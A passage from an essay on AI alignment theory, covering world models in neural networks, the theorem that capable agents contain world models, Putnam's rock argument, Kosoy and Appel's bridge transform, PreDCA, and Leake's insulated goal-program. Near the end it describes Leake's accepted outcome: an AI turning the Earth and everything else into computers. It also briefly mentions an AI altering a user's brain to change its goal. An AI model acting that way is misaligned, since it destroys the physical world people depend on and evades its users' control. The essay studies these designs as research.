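Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that part of the failure came from how the earlier study presented positions to the network. The study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens that started out with random numbers, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places. The network learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud inside it.

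Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions each network received and scored how well a linear formula could recover different quantities from its internal state, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Past positions visible | Force on the planet | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
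| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given a long history of positions, the network fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler might have done. Given only two positions, it computed the force, as Newton would have. The network with the long history predicted orbits more accurately.

These results don't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. All the planets in the newer study orbit the same central mass, so the force depends only on distance and is easier to learn. The researchers also tested whether they could read the force from the network, not whether the network applies it to a new task. But the study does show that two networks can predict well and still have quite different internal representations, depending on a design choice that doesn't depend on knowing the physics.

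The difference matters when something disturbs the planet. Suppose a rocket speeds up a planet on a circular orbit by 10%. Its year becomes 42% longer, and its greatest distance from the sun increases by 53%. Someone who knows the law of force can calculate this from the planet's new position and velocity. A network that fits a single ellipse to 100 positions, most of them from before the push, will probably get it wrong. A counterfactual query is a similar disturbance, because it introduces a new question into a life whose earlier course the model has learned. A pointer therefore needs a model that computes the woman's reply from her state of mind and the question. A model that continues the pattern of her earlier replies could predict her ordinary letters better and still get her reply to the new question wrong.

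### What a capable agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned the probabilities that govern its environment. People can recover those probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching what it chooses.

Suppose a lever opens a door with a fixed probability, and an agent has to pull it 20 times. Before pulling, the agent presses either a green button, which means it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times, or a red button, which means it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. You repeat the offer for different values of *k*. If the true probability is 0.35, the chance of at most six openings is 42% and the chance of at most seven is 60%, so a perfect agent presses red for *k* = 6 and green for *k* = 7. The switch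 happens at 7 out of 20, which equals the true probability of 0.35.

Real agents make mistakes. Let *p* be the true probability, *n* the largest number of steps in the goals, and δ the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *n* = 201 and δ = 0.1, a probability of 0.35 is recovered to within about 0.05. In a test with 20 states and five actions, the recovered model was fairly accurate even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But the theorem requires goals with several steps. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can act perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities.

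This is encouraging for the general idea that a capable AI will have a model to point into, but much less so for a pointer to one person. For an event with a probability of one in 1,000, the same formula allows an error of 0.0033, more than three times the probability, so the agent may treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. A readable question appearing in place of QACI's random file is far less likely than that. A counterfactual query also depends on causes, and Richens and colleagues note that their agents don't need to know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

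The theorem covers only worlds that the agent can observe completely, and nobody can observe a person's thoughts completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to partly hidden worlds and to agents that choose partly at random, as long as they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states. The agent therefore has to know how likely those states are, even if it never finds out whether it has succeeded.

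Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals refer only to what it can observe can be perfect without knowing the hidden world. For example, an AI that learns to produce replies indistinguishable from the woman's needs to know only as much about her mind as shows in the replies. To require it to know more, designers would have to train it on goals that mention what she actually thinks and check whether it had achieved them. They could do that only if they already had a way to find her thoughts in a model.

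## Does defining the goal over computations remove the need for physics?

An old console game can run on a modern laptop, although the laptop's chips have almost nothing in common with the console's. If a person is also a program, one that runs on a brain, a goal could refer to the program without mentioning the brain. For example, the goal could refer to what the program outputs when given a particular question. That output is the same whether the person's world consists of particles, fields or the cells of a cellular automaton, so an AI that replaced its theory of matter wouldn't have to translate the goal.

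Someone still has to find P, and nobody has the woman's source code, so the definition has to use a description like "the program that this brain runs". That description requires a test for whether a physical system runs a given program, and some philosophers have argued that the usual test is worthless because everything passes it.

### Does a rock run every program?

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every program of a simple kind. For example, a program might alternate between two states, A and B. A rock is always changing slightly, so over seven minutes it is in a different physical state each minute. If A stands for its states in minutes 1, 3, 5 and 7, and B for its states in minutes 2, 4 and 6, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the program does. John Searle similarly argued that, by the usual definition of computing, the wall behind him was running the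 word processor WordStar, because some pattern among its moving molecules would match the program's structure.

If they are right, every rock runs P and also runs a program that gives the opposite answers, so "the program that this brain runs" would not refer to any particular program.

David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a program also determines what happens in states it never enters. Putnam's labels cover only a single history, so if the rock had been slightly warmer in minute 3, its state would have had no label. Chalmers conceded that a rock with a clock and a dial still counts as running any program that takes no input and has no internal structure. But a program's state usually has many parts, so he also required each part to correspond to its own piece of the physical system and change in the right way depending on the others. With ten two-valued parts, there are 1,024 combined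 states, and the system has to produce the right next value of every part from each of them. A computer does this, but a rock is very unlikely to.

This is a good reply to Putnam, but it reintroduces the need for physics. To check what the parts of a brain would have done in other circumstances, you need a model of the brain detailed enough to include those parts.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

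Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked out a mathematical test in their theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism. Filan (2022) interviewed Kosoy, then a research associate at MIRI, about the theory in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. An ordinary hypothesis is a single probability distribution, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions and does not specify which of them is more likely.

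The reasoner described earlier considered only two chances of heads for a fair coin, 0.4 and 0.7, and became almost certain of 0.4. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be that the chance is somewhere from 0.4 to 0.7, which is vaguer but true. The agent judges each plan by its worst expected loss over that range. If a bet costs 1 when the coin lands tails and nothing when it lands heads, the expected loss is between 0.3 and 0.6. The agent counts it as 0.6, so it would rather pay a fixed 0.5 than take the bet. Someone who spread their belief evenly over the range would expect to lose 0.45 and would take the bet.

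Such a hypothesis can also leave most of the world undescribed. "Every second symbol is 0, and the others could be anything" is true of many sequences that no program can produce. An agent with this hypothesis can make good use of the regular half without a theory of the rest. This addresses the failure of realizability, where no hypothesis describes the true world completely. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), infra-Bayesian agents can have performance guarantees even then. This matters when agents reason about each other. If Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation ever finishes, so Alice needs a hypothesis about Bob that leaves something out.

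For a value pointer, this means a hypothesis could describe a woman and her desk and leave the rest of the universe open. But if the set of possibilities it allows is too wide, every plan has the same terrible worst case and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

### How the bridge transform finds running programs

A physicalist hypothesis consists of a set Φ and a belief Θ. Φ contains the physical states that the universe could be in, and it can differ between hypotheses. One could use particles and another could use cells in a grid. Θ is a joint belief about physics and computations, expressed as a set of distributions over pairs of a physical state and a complete list of what every program outputs. Kosoy and Appel write Γ for the set of all such lists. If there were only two programs, each answering yes or no, Γ would have four members, three of them mathematically false.

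The "bridge transform" determines from Θ which programs are running. It adds to each pair a set α of the output lists that the physical world leaves open. The actual list must be in α, and replacing it with any other member of α, while keeping the physical state fixed, must give a pair that Θ still allows. A program counts as running when every list in α agrees on its output, because the physical world has then settled that output.

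Suppose P can output only yes or no, and according to Θ the woman's answer file always matches P's output. If P outputs yes and the file reads "yes", α cannot also contain no, because replacing yes with no while leaving the file alone would give a world where P outputs no and the file reads "yes", which Θ rules out. So α contains only yes, and P is running. But if nobody ever shows the woman the question, the file stays blank whatever P outputs. Replacing yes with no then gives a world that Θ allows, so α can contain both outputs, and P need not be running.

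In an intermediate case, a lamp turns green with 90% probability if P outputs yes and 20% if P outputs no, and is otherwise red. The two distributions share 20 percentage points of green and 10 of red. In that shared 30%, the lamp's colour might not depend on P, so the transform assigns a probability of at least 70% to P running. This minimum is the total variation distance between the distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

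The example also shows why Kosoy and Appel need sets of distributions. Θ has to leave P's output completely open, without assigning it a probability. If Θ were a single ordinary distribution, the transform would classify nearly every program as always running.

Coarse-graining can hide a running program from the test, just as it can hide a file. If a model records only the number of live cells in each block, and yes and no give the same counts, then the model is consistent with P not running at all. Kosoy and Appel prove that refining Φ can reveal more running programs but never makes one disappear. They also prove that finer detail reveals nothing new about programs if it depends on them only through the coarse state. So if a model of neurons already shows that P is running, discovering a new particle inside the neurons won't change that.

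But leaving out a single variable can hide a program entirely. Suppose the computer flips a coin and reverses the woman's answer before storing it if the coin lands tails. A model that includes both the coin and the file shows P running. If the model omits the coin, the file contains "yes" half the time whatever P outputs, and the minimum probability that P is running falls from 100% to zero. An encrypted disk is similar, with the key in place of the coin.

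Kosoy and Appel combine hypotheses with different physics by applying the transform to each one separately, discarding Φ and averaging what is left. The remainder describes only programs and their outputs. The goal is a loss function over these, so the same goal can score a world of particles and a world of fields.

Diamonds are harder to define in this scheme than people, because a person who is a program can be defined without a theory of physics. For diamonds, Kosoy and Appel suggest choosing a theory of physics in which diamonds exist, and counting a history as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. The designer has to pick the theory, and two theories that agree about diamonds in our universe may disagree in another. Kosoy and Appel also leave open what to do if the theory is probabilistic.

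### What counts as running

The bridge transform deals with Putnam's rock much as Chalmers does, except that it varies the mathematics instead of the physical state. The test is whether the rock would have been any different if P had output "no". On any simple theory of rocks it wouldn't have been, and labelling the rock's states afterwards doesn't change that.

Somebody could write a Θ in which the rock's atoms do depend on P. But that hypothesis would need a long table matching arrangements of atoms to outputs, and a prior that favours short hypotheses would give it hardly any weight. The argument against the rock therefore rests on a preference for simplicity, which is reasonable but doesn't prove Putnam wrong. The original transform can also establish that a program is running, but it can never rule out that others are running too, in detail that the model leaves out.

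"Running" is a broad term here. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) counts 63 objects arranged in a 7 by 9 grid as the universe computing 7 × 9. By the same standard, a printout of the woman's answer counts as running P on that question, because a different output would have meant a different printout. The transform detects that the world reveals an output, which doesn't show that anything carried out the steps.

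That is a problem for a pointer, because the shorter program that lacks the woman's disposition to consult others agrees with P on every question she has ever answered. Once a hypothesis includes that agreement, a world that determines P's outputs on those questions also determines the shorter program's, so both count as running. Telling them apart requires Γ to include smaller computations, such as what each group of her neurons does, and Φ to be detailed enough to show their results. Defining the goal over computations therefore leaves open the same question of how much detail a model of a person needs.

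"Running" may also not be objective. If Θ is certain of a mathematical fact, that fact automatically counts as physically settled, even though Θ is only somebody's belief. Kosoy and Appel tentatively answer that an agent that has learned a fact is part of the universe, so the universe now contains a record of that fact.

### Finding the user among the causes of the AI

Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) uses the bridge transform to find the person an AI should serve. PreDCA points to that person's values, whereas QACI points to her answers. For each hypothesis, the AI works out which programs are running and which of those are agents, then looks for its own precursors. An agent is a precursor if it could have acted in a way that prevented the AI's code from ever running. The woman who launched the AI is a precursor because she could have chosen not to launch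 it.

The user's employer might also be a precursor, as might a being that is simulating the whole scene. To narrow the search, Kosoy proposes identifying the user as the precursor in the tightest causal loop with the AI, since the user sees nearly everything the AI displays and her actions quickly reach its sensors. A later version discards any hypothesis that contains several users or none. Finally, the AI works out the user's utility function and acts on it. Only programs that were running before the AI started count, so the AI can't change its goal by altering her brain.

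The search for precursors fails if the world model is too exact. If the hypothesis Θ implies that the woman definitely launches the AI, then supposing that she doesn't contradicts Θ, and the test has no result. One of Kosoy's suggestions is to use coarser versions of Θ, which avoid the contradiction by leaving her choice open.

Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person wants, which is a problem for reading off a utility function. Kosoy disagrees with their conclusion. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes scoring each candidate utility function by the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well by it, minus the length of the utility function. Suppose it takes 500 bits to define winning at chess, and the shortest program that wins as often as a certain player is 10,000 bits long. "She wants to win" scores 9,500. "She wants to make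 exactly the moves she makes" takes about 10,000 bits to state, so it scores about zero.

This deals well with the contrived explanations by considering only those in which the person is trying to score highly. It excludes, for example, an explanation in which she always seeks what she hates. The restriction is sensible, and it is the kind of normative assumption that Mindermann and Armstrong said an observer would have to add. Kosoy had conjectured that a perfect agent's behaviour fixes its utility function almost uniquely. A reader's question led her to call the conjecture "obviously false" as stated, because you can change what the agent would get after an action it never takes without changing what it does. Other versions of the conjecture may still be true.

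### The price in values and computing time

The original theory requires what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Roughly, a world that runs more programs can never be worse than one that runs fewer. If an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room, a world with both must be the best and a world with neither must be the worst, even if the agent hates green.

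The condition follows from the transform giving only a minimum, which means any program might be running unseen. The agent plans for the worst case, so if it preferred that some program not run, it would have to assume that the program was running somewhere in every possible world. That preference would never affect a decision, so the agent's choices can depend only on which programs it prefers to have running.

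Most people can imagine a life worse than death, so this is a serious fault in a theory meant to represent human values. Kosoy and Appel considered several ways out, including accepting the principle. They also argued that an AI with a monotonic version of its user's values would usually act well. It would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only after much else had gone wrong. About a year later, Kosoy still called monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

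Ogren removes the condition with a "conservative" bridge transform, which assumes that a program isn't running unless the hypothesis implies that it must be. An AI can then want to prevent a computation. Ogren illustrates a drawback of this change with one physical state and one program that outputs 1 or 2. A hypothesis that allows everything should leave open whether the program is running, but under the conservative transform it implies that the program isn't. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the program counts as running, so a more informed hypothesis implies something that the less informed one had ruled out. Kosoy describes the solution as "seemingly satisfactory", but thinks the old principle still reflects something true about learning, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't.

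The theory is also very hard to compute with. Ten yes-or-no programs have 1,024 possible lists of outputs, and those lists form about 10^308 different sets α. A brain would involve far more than ten programs. Kosoy and Appel list how much computation the transform takes as a topic for further study, and their original results cover only finite sets of programs and states. Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap, since nobody has proved how well a physicalist agent would learn from experience. Kosoy has since sketched a definition of such learning.

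Kosoy has also renamed the theory "formal computational realism", and PreDCA is now called "computational superimitation". Writing for herself and the research group CORAL, she hopes eventually to build a superintelligent AI based on some descendant of this scheme. She would do so only if the theory were "much, much more developed", researchers had tested its assumptions on small models, and other projects were about to build an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.

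### Giving up the physical world

With Leake's insulated goal-program, the AI doesn't have to find a person in the physical world. Its goal is to run one fixed program, exactly as written. The program might contain simulated researchers with as much time as they need to solve alignment, or it might search through possible worlds and have simulated people keep the good ones. If the program is deterministic and takes no input, the AI can't influence what happens inside it, so the simulated people don't face a superintelligence trying to manipulate them.

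An AI whose only goal is to run a program has no reason to leave anything else alone. Leake expects it to turn everything that exists, including the Earth, into computers, and accepts this: "i give up on the literal physical world around us". On this view, people, or at least their values, need only survive inside the program. One reader had always assumed that everyone would end up living as software, and had never considered that people might care about the state of the physical world itself. Many people surely do, and anyone who thinks a copy of their daughter isn't their daughter will think Leake gives up too much.

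Another reader objected that nobody knows how to make an AI want to run a program. Someone pointed out in reply that infra-Bayesian physicalism already expresses goals in terms of which programs should run. The two ideas fit together well, because even the monotonicity principle is harmless when the whole goal is for one program to run. But a broad sense of "running" would be disastrous. If a record of the program's output counted as running it, the AI might find a shortcut to the output and never simulate anyone's life, so the goal would have to include the intermediate steps.

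The program must also contain people. Leake's suggestions include uploading them, building rough stand-ins from neural networks, reconstructing them from a copy of the internet, and simulating the Earth. The same reader thought uploads probably won't exist before very capable AI does. Each option needs an accurate model of somebody, so the designers have to deal with the physics of the brain before launch, when a mistake would do the most harm. Unlike an AI with a pointer, this one could not later check the model against the original person.

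### One bridge rule in place of many

Kosoy and Appel say that physicalist hypotheses need no bridge rules, and in one respect this is a real improvement. An AI that uses the ordinary universal prior describes the world through its own camera. The hypothesis "physics is normal until every pixel turns black, and then the fine-structure constant doubles" is therefore hardly longer than "physics is normal", so the AI has to take it seriously, even though covering a camera doesn't change physics. A physicalist hypothesis would have to describe the camera in terms of particles before making an exception for it, which takes many bits.

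Kosoy and Appel also considered attaching to each Φ a map that translates physical states into the terms of the agent's values. They rejected the idea because such a map is just another bridge rule. The bridge transform replaces these separate rules with one rule that works the same way for every theory of physics.

The transform still relies on Θ, though, to specify how physical states depend on programs. If Θ is wrong about how the woman's neurons depend on P, the transform will find the wrong program. Bridge rules of the old kind may also return. Kosoy suspects that humans might not be physicalist agents, and has sketched a variant for that case in which each hypothesis includes a map from physical states to the user's actions and observations. The map's length counts against the hypothesis. Kosoy defends this by arguing that if a short map made a false hypothesis convincing to the AI,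 it would be just as convincing to the user.

So the dependence on physics is smaller, and it now lies in the bridge between physics and computation. The goal no longer mentions matter, and a hypothesis can be wrong about quarks and still identify the woman, as long as it is detailed enough to show which computations her brain carries out and gets them right. The approach also assumes that a person is a program. Kosoy now says that her theory can be read as a rejection of physicalism, because it treats a physical theory as meaningless until somebody joins it to beliefs about computation. A designer who doesn't share that view has less reason to think that finding the right program means finding the right person.
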